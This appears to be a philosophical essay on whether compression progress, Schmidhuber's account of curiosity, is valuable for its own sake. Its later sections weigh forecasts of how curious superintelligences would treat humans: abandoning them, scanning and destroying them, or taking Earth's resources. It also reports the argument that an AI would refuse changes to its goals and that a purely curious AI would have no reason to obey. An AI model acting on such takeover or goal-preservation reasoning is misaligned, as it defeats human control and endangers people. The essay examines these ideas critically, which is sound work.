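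All the models in these studies also learned by predicting the next token. The correlation therefore supports the weak form for language models, mostly when comparing models that differ a lot in compression. It is a poor guide to which of two models with nearly the same loss is more capable, as GPT-4o and o3 show. It offers little evidence about people or animals, since nobody has measured how many bits they need to store what they have seen.

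## Arguments for and against valuing compression progress for its own sake

Even if all intelligence were compression, we could still ask why a mind should want to compress better for its own sake. Schmidhuber does not answer this in his 2008 paper, so the argument below is a reconstruction.

1. Compression progress needs no human-specific content. Any observer that stores data can make it, including an alien or a machine.
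2. It seems to cover much of what people find most worthwhile, since Schmidhuber traces both science and art to it.
3. It rejects both static and monotony, so it rules out two kinds of empty future.
4. Every intelligence has reason to seek it, because a better model of the world helps with almost any goal.
5. Anything with these four features is good for its own sake.

It follows that compression progress is good for its own sake.

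The third premise gives compression progress a real advantage over pleasure. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, imagines a mind that replays one perfect experience until the end of time. A goal of maximum pleasure might well favor that future, whereas a goal of compression progress would give it almost no value after the first few replays. (The key-revealing machine is a harder case, because it keeps yielding progress.)

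The first and fourth premises prove less than they seem to. Energy also has no human-specific content, and every intelligence has reason to seek it, but nobody concludes that energy is good for its own sake. The argument therefore depends heavily on the fifth premise, the only one about what is good.

### Higher complexity and the values of survivors

Schmidhuber's remarks about the distant future suggest a different argument. In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American, he asks readers not to think of humans as the crown of creation and calls civilization "an important step (but not the last one)" on the universe's path towards higher complexity. If the universe is on such a path, perhaps compression progress is good because it helps the universe become more complex.

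But the direction things are moving in may not be good. Physicists also expect the universe to end up in a cold, uniform state, and that is no reason to bring it about sooner. Higher complexity also differs from compression progress. A more complex world takes more bits to describe, while an observer makes compression progress by learning to describe its observations in fewer bits. Added complexity leads to compression progress only when it contains patterns that an observer can discover.

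In the email interview *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber predicts that people will build AIs with many conflicting goals, and that physics and the available resources will determine which goals win. He asks which values are "good" and answers: "The survivors will define this in hindsight, since only survivors promote their values."

This is plausible as a prediction about what future minds will believe, but not as an account of what *is* good, because it implies that slavery would become good if a slaveholding state killed everyone who objected to it. It also makes the value of compression progress depend on which minds prevail. An AI that learned just enough to copy itself quickly might outcompete a curious one, and then compression progress would not be good.

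Schmidhuber puts "good" in quotation marks, so he may mean only that survivors will decide what people *call* good. That claim is easier to accept, but it doesn't support any particular value.

### From intelligence to value

A shorter argument is that intelligence is compression and intelligence is good, so compression is good. Even if both premises are true, they imply only that it is good to compress well. To conclude that it is good to keep getting better at compression, we would need the premise that *becoming* more intelligent is good for its own sake.

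No discovery about how intelligence works can provide that premise. According to Hume's Law, facts about how things are never by themselves imply how they ought to be. Yudkowsky applies this to machines in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). An AI's ability to model the world accurately and plan superbly doesn't determine what it should aim for.

The usefulness of learning does not show that it is valuable for its own sake either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* gives the example of cash hidden in a mattress, which can help its owner get all sorts of things but is good only for what it can buy. Instrumental value also depends on something else being valuable for its own sake. If learning is good because it helps with every goal, at least some of those goals must be good for another reason.

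Usefulness also justifies only a limited amount of learning. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky describes a machine that wants only paperclips. It studies hard at first, then less and less as improvements become harder to find, and finally uses its best method over and over. Suppose it has 1,000 days, and after $r$ days of study it can make $\sqrt{r}$ tons of paperclips a day. Its total output is

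$$(1000 - r)\sqrt{r},$$

which is largest when $r$ is about 333. The machine should study for a third of its time and then stop. Competition might keep it learning for longer, because rivals would keep changing its surroundings, but it would lose that reason if the rivals disappeared.

Many people accept something close to the missing premise. The philosopher Lewis Ross argues in *The Virtue of Curiosity* that curiosity is a virtue only in someone who values knowledge apart from its uses. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Lynch thinks that caring about truth for its own sake is part of intellectual integrity, and so part of a flourishing life.

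Yudkowsky also thinks evolution gave people a taste for novelty because exploring was useful, and that they now want new insights for their own sake, just as people enjoy sex even when they use birth control. But he thinks other rational minds need not share this value, so something like compression progress can be valuable to people for its own sake without being a universal value.

Some philosophers who call truth a fundamental value mean only that it is the right standard for judging beliefs, which leaves open how much true beliefs are worth. Ernest Sosa compares evaluating beliefs to evaluating coffee. Coffee experts can treat a good cup as the goal even if coffee isn't really worth anything.

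### Grains of sand and phone books

If knowledge is good for its own sake, trivial knowledge should apparently be good too. Treanor (2013), in *The Measure of Knowledge*, quotes Sosa's example of a random cubic foot of the Sahara. It contains a vast number of facts about the distance and direction from one grain of sand to another, and hardly any of them could interest anyone. Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, asks whether someone who declines to spend an evening memorizing the phone book for Topeka, Kansas, has really missed anything.

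Compression progress accounts for these examples well. The positions of the grains follow almost no pattern, so an observer who recorded them would use many bits and save hardly any. It also explains why learning a truth too early, such as the ending of a film, can be bad. A viewer who already knows the ending has less left to work out as the clues appear.

However, compression progress gives almost no value to some facts that matter a great deal. Suppose a woman learns after a war that her brother is alive. The news takes one bit to store and simplifies little else that she knows. She would want to know even if she could never see him or write to him, so the news has value beyond its usefulness.

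Valuing compression progress for its own sake can also rank trivial patterns above important discoveries. Someone who notices that all 50,000 numbers in a phone book start with the same three digits saves about ten bits per number, or 500,000 bits. An astronomer with 1,000 recorded positions of a planet, at 30 bits each, has only 30,000 bits of data, so no law of motion could save more than that on those records. A defender can reply that the astronomer's law also applies to falling apples and much else. That reply is weaker for a discovery that applies to very little data, such as how to read a single ancient inscription.

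*Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry* (Treanor, 2012) gives a different answer to the problem of trivial truths. It compares a sentence about the distance between two grains of sand with one about how stars form from collapsing clouds of hydrogen. Most people would rather know the second, but Treanor denies that this shows they want something besides truth, since the second sentence may contain more of it. Gold miners likewise prefer a vein to a speck of dust because it contains more gold. He considers counting sentences a poor way to measure truth, just as counting swigs is a poor way to measure whisky.

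Treanor proposes that how much someone knows depends on how closely their picture of the world resembles the world. Some truths increase this resemblance more than others. He admits, however, that nobody understands similarity very well.

Bits are a better unit than sentences, because repeating a fact in different words adds little to its description length. But a bit saved in describing the phone book still counts as much as a bit saved in describing the planets. To use Treanor's answer, a defender would have to explain why some resemblances matter more than others, and that explanation would serve the same purpose as Looks's weights.

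Perhaps people value understanding rather than knowledge. A trained mechanic has many beliefs about cars that fit together and explain one another, and finding such connections is a lot like finding a shorter description. Krenn and Champion imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. They think scientists would still want to know how it makes its predictions, which suggests that good predictions are not enough. A defender of compression progress could reply that the oracle itself takes many bits to describe, and that understanding it means finding a shorter description.

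### Cruel and idle curiosity

*Epistemic restraint and the vice of curiosity* (Manson, 2012) gives Unit 731 of the Japanese military as its most disturbing example. During the Second World War, the unit's scientists tested anthrax and plague on Chinese civilians and cut open men, women and children without anesthetic. The Americans who captured the scientists granted them clemency because they valued the results so highly. If compression progress were the only thing of value, the experiments would have been wrong only if they prevented more learning than they produced.

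A defender could say that the knowledge was good but the suffering far outweighed it. Philosophers would say that the knowledge has *pro tanto* value. For example, a man goes to the hospital with a dislocated shoulder, and the doctors fix it, but he catches meningitis in the waiting room. The repaired shoulder counts in favor of the visit even though the visit was bad overall. This view of knowledge is sensible, but it requires suffering to be bad in its own right, so compression progress can no longer be the only value.

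The purpose of an inquiry can also matter. Manson imagines two chemists, Brad and Tina, who both want to find out whether a substance causes pain when swallowed. Brad wants to use it for torture, while Tina hopes to use it against bowel cancer and is worried about side effects. Both could make the same compression progress.

Sometimes the problem is what the person learns. In another of Manson's examples, a man breaks into his neighbor's house, reads the neighbor's diary and learns that the neighbor has cancer. Manson argues that a good person would not seek such private facts without a strong reason. It is unclear whether the man's knowledge has any value, even value that other considerations outweigh.

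Idle curiosity is less serious. Manson describes a gifted scientist who wants to understand color vision but spends most of her waking hours reading celebrity magazines. Celebrity lives have patterns, so she is probably learning something. Manson sees little wrong with reading such magazines to relax, and objects mainly when it takes the place of something better.

Ross is stricter, and thinks virtuous curiosity must concern significant questions, continue until it reaches a thorough answer, and come at the right time. Compression progress can explain some of his examples. A student who learns historical dates but never their causes has a list that barely compresses, and someone who spends years trying to build a perpetual-motion machine will eventually stop learning from the failures. Compression progress less clearly explains why Ross ranks fundamental science above football transfers,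 since the transfer market also has patterns to discover.

In *Why We Should Be Curious about Each Other*, Bortolotti and Murphy-Hollies (2023) also treat curiosity as a virtue only when it has a worthwhile object and a good motive. On all these accounts, learning something is not enough to make curiosity admirable.

### Pain, friendship, books and complete knowledge

Schmidhuber applies his theory to science, art, music and humor, where learning plausibly matters. Other parts of life are harder to cover.

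If compression progress were the only value, a morphine injection that stopped a dying patient's constant pain would be worthless, or even harmful if it made the patient drowsy. Constant pain is predictable, so its absence teaches the patient almost nothing. Relief often helps people learn later, but this patient has no time left to learn. Schmidhuber's theory of behavior avoids this problem because it treats pain as an external signal, separate from curiosity, but a theory of what is good for its own sake has to account for pain.

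New friends learn a lot about each other. After forty years, they may know each other's stories and opinions so well that a stranger would be more informative. A defender of valuing compression progress for its own sake could reply that old friends still surprise each other sometimes, and that the friendship's value lies in those surprises. But then replacing an old friend with a slightly more surprising stranger would be an improvement, and most people would think anyone who did so had misunderstood friendship.

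Rereading a loved book is a less clear case. A good book often reveals something new on the third reading, but by the twentieth, the reader may love it because every sentence is familiar. One reader commenting on *In Praise of Boredom* similarly asks whether a musician who has studied a Bach partita for a lifetime, and can take it apart completely, would lose interest in it. Schmidhuber can call the music beautiful though no longer interesting, but if its beauty makes it worth hearing, then beauty has value in addition to compression progress.

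The last case is a mind that has learned everything it can. However great its understanding, on the strict view nothing that happens to it afterward has value, because only *gaining* understanding counts. Yudkowsky raises a related worry in *Fun Theory*, that a sufficiently intelligent mind might generalize so well that all problems would look the same to it. A more intelligent mind would then run out of valuable things to learn sooner.

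There is also a case that favors compression progress. *Complex Novelty* quotes Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which a character named Peer has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before he took up woodwork, he eagerly studied higher mathematics and proved new results. Many readers will feel that his life has become worse even though he is perfectly content, a judgment that compression progress can explain and pleasure can't.

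### One good among several

Yudkowsky argues that human value has many parts and that leaving out just one can ruin the future. For example, a mind that wanted everything people want except real discoveries might enjoy an endless feeling of discovery instead. He lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities. Compression progress is closest to boredom and includes neither sympathy nor consciousness.

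Arbital's *Complexity of value* concludes that no simple goal written directly into an AI would lead it to do the right things. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* reproduces the philosopher William Frankena's long list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, which includes knowledge and novelty, but also friendship, freedom and peace. A single principle might still explain all these goods, but the cases above suggest that it isn't compression progress.

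A defender can accept all this and claim only that compression progress is one good among several. This is probably the most defensible version of the value claim. In *Truth as a Fundamental Value*, Pritchard similarly argues that truth can be a fundamental value even if some truths matter more than others and other values sometimes outweigh it. Valuing compression progress in this way does not require Yudkowsky's strongest conclusion, because a future without novelty could be much worse than ours and still be worth something.

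But adding compression progress to a list of values isn't enough. Suppose each bit saved is worth only a billionth as much as a year of friendship. The key-revealing machine saves nearly 8 billion bits on each gigabyte, so 22 hours of watching it would be worth almost eight years of friendship. To avoid this, the defender could say that further bits matter less and less, or that only new kinds of insight count. Yudkowsky prefers something like the second option, and argues that a video game level doesn't become new because its pixels have a slightly different color. But someone then has to decide which differences are large enough to matter, and he expects that aliens might decide differently. The value would then have more human content than the first premise allows.

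### Whose progress counts

If a million students learn the same law of physics, each makes compression progress, and it seems right to count them all. But then a million identical machines learning the same lesson from the same data would be a million times as good as one. If we filled the universe with these machines, each would satisfy the third premise because it would never repeat itself, yet the universe as a whole would be as monotonous as Peer's warehouse of table legs.

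If we count each discovery only once, the monotony has no value, but neither does a child's discovery of something that adults already know.

Adding up progress also rewards ignorance, because an observer with a worse starting description has more bits to save. The observer who began with false beliefs about a fair coin, for example, made progress that was unavailable to a better-informed one. Someone who wanted to increase the total could therefore create minds with false beliefs and then correct those beliefs. A penalty for lost bits would not prevent this, because the new minds never had better beliefs to lose.

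Observers also store different amounts of data. Suppose one records a pendulum ten times a second at 8 bits per reading (80 bits per second), and another records it 1,000 times a second at 16 bits per reading (16,000 bits per second). If both learn the same law and can then predict nearly every reading, the second saves about 200 times as many bits, but it seems strange to call its discovery 200 times as valuable. We could compare the *fraction* of bits each observer saves, but then a tiny discovery by an observer with very little data could count as much as a scientist's life's work.

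Treanor thinks we can at least compare how much different people know. If an injury destroyed all his knowledge except what he knew about his hometown, most people would clearly know more than he did. But he also points out that we can sometimes rank things without being able to assign them amounts. For example, one object is harder than another if it can scratch the other without being scratched, but we can't tell from this how hard either is. We would need amounts to add up compression progress across observers.

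It may also matter whether anyone experiences the progress. Yudkowsky imagines a universe where a machine without consciousness makes real discoveries and nobody is there to enjoy them. He thinks such a universe "might as well not be", though he is unsure whether such a machine is possible.

If Llama 2 learned to compress all its training text as well as it compresses Wikipedia, training saved about 58 trillion bits, ignoring the size of the model. If compression progress is valuable even when nobody experiences it, that training was a great good in itself, even if nobody ever used the model. Deleting the model and training another from scratch on the same text would be just as good again.

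## Forecasts of what curious superintelligences would do with humans

Compression progress could be good in itself and still be a dangerous goal for a powerful machine. Two well-known forecasts assume that superintelligent AIs will be curious. Schmidhuber expects most of them to lose interest in people and leave for space. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, expects a curious AI to keep people around because people are interesting.

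These forecasts are weak evidence, because nobody has observed a superintelligence and the curious agents that researchers have built mostly explore mazes, video games and toy rooms. Both men extrapolate from a drive that future AIs may not have, and they reach nearly opposite conclusions from the same premise. We can still check whether each conclusion follows from that premise.

### AIs that leave for space

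Schmidhuber predicts in a 2017 Scientific American essay that AIs that invent their own goals will quickly improve themselves and notice that nearly all resources lie beyond Earth. He expects some to stay fascinated with life, at least until they fully understand it, but most to find space more interesting. Their robot factories will copy themselves, starting in the asteroid belt, and will transform the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, with humans playing no significant part.

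Schmidhuber explained why he finds this reassuring in a 2018 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said AIs would at first want to understand life and their own origins in human civilization, but would lose interest once they understood them, as anyone does. Other AIs would then be their most interesting source of information, and people would have "protection through lack of interest".

Schmidhuber's later statements are broadly similar. In a talk, *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he said that AI scientists would be "super interested" in how they emerged from civilization, though only specialists would care about the details. According to the summary of an interview, Metacast's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), he expects them to want to protect life.

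In May 2026, Schmidhuber said humanity may be the beginning of the evolution of intelligence rather than its final stage (Media Marketing's *While the world is discovering ChatGPT*, 2026). Two months later, an interviewer asked whether he still thought that people who stayed human would have no role in shaping the world. He said his opinion had not changed and that such people would "remain irrelevant" (transcript in StationLM's *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber*, 2026). He now suggests that the expansion into space might start on Mercury. In September 2026, he became chief scientific advisor to Tokyo-based Sakana AI, where he will work with its laboratory for self-improving AI.

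If Anyone Builds It attributes to Schmidhuber the view that AIs will by default be fascinated by humanity and protective of it. That fits the 2025 summary but leaves out his prediction, made since at least 2017, that they will lose interest in humans.

### Sunlight and rock

Schmidhuber told a United Nations summit in 2017 that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, according to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017). Earth blocks a disc of light with a radius $R$ of 6,371 kilometers. At Earth's distance $d$ of 149.6 million kilometers, the Sun's light has spread over a whole sphere, so Earth's share is

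$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10},$$

or one part in 2.2 billion. His figure is correct.

Earth has a much larger share of the solar system's rock than of the Sun's light. It has about half the mass of the four rocky planets, while the entire asteroid belt has less than a thousandth of Earth's mass. The giant planets are much heavier, but they consist largely of hydrogen and helium. An AI short of metal rather than energy would therefore have less reason to leave Earth alone than the sunlight figure suggests.

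### People as the most interesting thing around

In a July 2023 online talk about the newly founded xAI, Musk called a maximally curious and truth-seeking AI the safest kind, because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). He thought all the other planets, moons and asteroids combined were probably less interesting than people.

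Musk also said he was building AI himself because spectators don't get to decide the outcome. In August 2026 he was still arguing that his company needed to build powerful AI before others did, but Landymore (2026) could not make sense of his reason in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*.

Musk is probably right that people are more interesting than Mars, but a superintelligence could rearrange Earth's atoms, so people would have to be more interesting than anything it could build in their place. People would not meet that standard for an AI that is curious in Schmidhuber's sense. By Schmidhuber's estimate, a person takes in about 100,000 bits a second, so eight billion people take in about 100 terabytes a second. Even if an AI recorded all of it and then compressed it to nothing, its reward could not exceed that rate. Without needing farms or cities,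 one large data center could produce encrypted data faster and then reveal the keys, as in Yudkowsky's thought experiment.

Musk could fairly reply that he means curiosity as people know it, and that a person would find such a machine dull. But the AI would then need something like human taste as well as a drive to learn. Its designers would have to specify that taste or train the AI to have it, and how the AI treated people would depend on how well they did so.

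### How long the interest would last

In Schmidhuber's theory, an AI could lose interest in people long before it understood them, although he says that interest ends with understanding. The controller seeks the fastest progress available, so an AI would stop studying people as soon as it could learn faster from something else, even if it still had much to learn about them.

People keep producing new things to learn about, such as novels, quarrels and religions. But an AI that has learned the general patterns of human behavior would need few extra bits to record one more quarrel, just as a model that has learned to compress encyclopedia articles gains little from the next one. People could stay interesting for longer if each discovery about them uncovered new puzzles, as Herrmann and Schmidhuber think happens in biology.

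Schmidhuber's claim that AIs will be most interested in one another is also less certain than it sounds, because his argument for it has little to do with compression progress. In a 2017 BCG interview, *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he observes that politicians are mostly interested in other politicians and frogs in other frogs, because they share goals and can therefore cooperate or compete. That is a reason to pay attention to others like oneself, but an AI seeking compression progress would find an exact copy of itself easy to predict, and therefore boring. Other AIs would hold its interest only if they did things it could not yet predict but could learn to.

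### The comparison with ants

In the same interview, Schmidhuber uses ants to argue that people need not fear a smarter species. He says that we are not very interested in ants and don't kill them just because we are smarter, and that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the people. That comparison probably overstates their weight, since Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that ants have about a fifth of humanity's biomass. But their estimate of 20 quadrillion ants is still about 2.5 million per person.

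Human indifference does not protect an individual nest. Builders pour concrete over anthills without any ill will towards ants, because the anthills are in the way of a road. Ants survive as a group because they are small, breed quickly and can live in places that people hardly use. People need farmland, fresh water and a stable climate. In those respects we are more like elephants, which have lost most of their range to human settlement and farming.

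Another difference is that people build AIs, whereas ants did not make us. Conitzer acknowledges this in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, which uses the same comparison for another purpose. The difference could help people, because whoever builds an AI has some influence over what it cares about. But it also gives an AI a reason to worry about people that we don't have to worry about ants, because people might switch it off or build a rival.

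### Whether an indifferent AI would leave Earth alone

The best argument that a superintelligence would spare humans is that it would lose very little by leaving Earth alone. It could give up Earth's sunlight and still have more than 99.9999999% of the Sun's output. But if it had no interest in people, it would gain nothing by giving up even that small amount. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, Earth would go dark unless it deliberately left a gap.

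Space may have far more energy, but the AIs also have to start on Earth and build the equipment to reach it. In the 2026 interview, Schmidhuber expects the turning point to be a robot that can operate all existing machines and so make more robots. The first such robots would need mines, power stations and factories that people are already using.

Schmidhuber could reply that this is when the AIs will be most fascinated with life. On that view, their interest protects people until the AIs are far enough away not to threaten them. This is the strongest version of his forecast, but it assumes that the fascination lasts until the AIs no longer need anything from Earth and that fascinated AIs would treat people well.

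### What studying people requires

In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander observes that plenty of scientists find fruit flies fascinating, but the flies seldom benefit. Ants seldom benefit from human interest either. Some of the people most interested in ant nests pour molten aluminum into them to cast the tunnels.

Alexander argues that an AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer for comparison. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long rats struggle before they drown.

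A curious AI might not need living people. Alexander predicts that it would scan everyone, destroy the originals because they were inconvenient, and run simulations, most of them crude. After learning the general principles of intelligent life, it would move on and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

The best reply is that an AI can't know in advance what it will want to find out. A scan made today might leave out something that turns out to matter, and nobody can examine people who no longer exist. Since keeping Earth would take so few resources, a patient and curious AI might well preserve it, much as a museum keeps specimens that nobody has studied yet. This argument supports Musk's forecast better than his own comparison with Mars does.

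But it is an argument for keeping *some* people. A random sample of 10,000 is enough to estimate what share of humanity has some trait to within about one percentage point. Studying rarer traits would take a larger sample, but still far fewer than eight billion people. The argument also doesn't cover how the AI would treat the people it kept.

Even an AI rewarded for helping people might treat them badly. In one of Conitzer's imagined scenarios, humans get satisfaction from killing the anteaters that attack ants, so they farm anteaters, release them beside the colonies, and kill them. Similarly, an AI that enjoyed watching people solve problems might keep giving them problems.

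### Many AIs with different goals

Schmidhuber thinks a single dominant AI is unrealistic. He predicts trillions of kinds of AI with partly conflicting goals, all competing to survive. This variety makes it more likely that at least one of them will care about people, but also that at least one will want Earth for something else. If 1,000 AIs were each able to take over Earth, and each independently had a 99.9% chance of leaving it alone, the chance that all of them would leave it alone is about 37%.

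The AIs' decisions would depend on one another. Those that valued people might defend them, and the rest might respect one another's territory to avoid war. Schmidhuber also expects altruism to arise from self-interest. In the July 2026 interview, he describes robots that can solve certain tasks only together, so each has a reason to look after the others when they are in trouble. But an AI would have this reason to look after people only while it needed their help, and he expects unenhanced people to fall so far behind that other minds ignore them.

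He also finds market forces encouraging. In 2023 (Chartable's *Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber*) and again in the 2024 talk, he argued that companies want to sell AI to people and so have an incentive to make it useful to them. That is a good reason to expect helpful products, but his forecast is about AIs that set their own goals and no longer depend on customers, and the argument is much weaker for them.

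### Learning without curiosity

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares doubt that a superintelligence would be curious in the first place. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they argue that a mind can learn whatever it needs to by calculating how useful the information would be. If $U$ measures how well the mind achieves its goal, $a$ is an action and $o$ is what an investigation might reveal, the value of the information is

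$$\mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a,o]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a].$$

This is how well the mind expects to do if it investigates before choosing, minus how well it expects to do if it chooses now.

Suppose an AI wants only titanium and has time to mine one of two sites. The first is certain to yield 100 tons. The second has a 20% chance of yielding 300 tons and otherwise yields nothing. Without a survey, the AI should mine the first site. If a survey shows whether the second site has titanium, the AI can expect $0.2 \times 300 + 0.8 \times 100 = 140$ tons. The survey is therefore worth 40 tons, and the AI will give up as much as that to get it, even if it doesn't enjoy geology. Television static is worth nothing to it, because no picture would change where it should dig. It would have no use for the key-revealing machine either.

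Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind could do without curiosity even though nobody can foresee the value of every discovery. It could notice from past cases that digging at an odd patch of soil, as a curious person might do for no particular reason, sometimes turns up treasure. It could then adopt a policy of always investigating strange noises, and of investigating odd patches of soil when that takes little effort. They compare offering this mind a pill that made it feel curious to offering a person a pill that made them love opening car doors. People already open car doors when they need to, and someone who loved doing it might keep opening them instead of driving.

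Schmidhuber has a good reply, since he based his argument for curiosity on the limited computing power of real learners. The exact calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out when an agent plans many steps ahead, even for a superintelligence. It would need shortcuts, and a drive to learn is one. But the AI might keep such a shortcut as a habit only while it works, which is different from wanting to learn for its own sake.

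Yudkowsky and Soares concede that training could give an AI a real desire to explore, much as evolution did with people. They think such an AI might well replace the desire with a more efficient calculation. That seems right if the AI values exploring mainly as a means to something else. But they also argue that an AI that wants titanium cubes would refuse to be changed to want happiness instead, because there would then be fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued discovery for its own sake would refuse to stop valuing it.

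Musk's forecast depends on superintelligences being curious, and so does Schmidhuber's prediction that they will at first be fascinated with life. Schmidhuber's prediction that they will expand into space barely depends on curiosity, because the energy there would be useful for almost any goal.

### Making an AI curious on purpose

Musk's proposal is also a plan for building a safe AI, and Alexander doubts that anyone could carry it out. Developers train an AI by rewarding some behaviors and discouraging others, but many different goals can produce the same behavior during training. An AI that uncovers Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons looks curious, but its goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and ban people from having children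 because children make the world more complicated.

A curious superintelligence might also be drawn to complexity and eventually replace people with random noise, a planet-scale version of the noisy-TV problem. Alexander calls this example exaggerated, but suspects that something dull would satisfy most formal definitions of curiosity better than anything interesting would.

He accepts that every AI company, not just xAI, has difficulty training an AI to have a particular goal. He objects more specifically that curiosity is hard to test in ordinary use. When people use instruction-following AIs for office work, companies can find faults and fix them before the AIs become much more capable. It is less clear what office work a maximally curious AI would do, or whether it would help with safety research if it found insects more interesting.

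Musk prefers curiosity to programmed morality partly because he doubts that anyone should choose whose morality to program. Alexander sympathizes, but points out that choosing curiosity is also choosing a goal, and one that would be hard to reverse. Someone with an obedient AI could order it to be curious and then order it to stop if it started dissecting people, whereas an AI built only to be curious would have no reason to obey.
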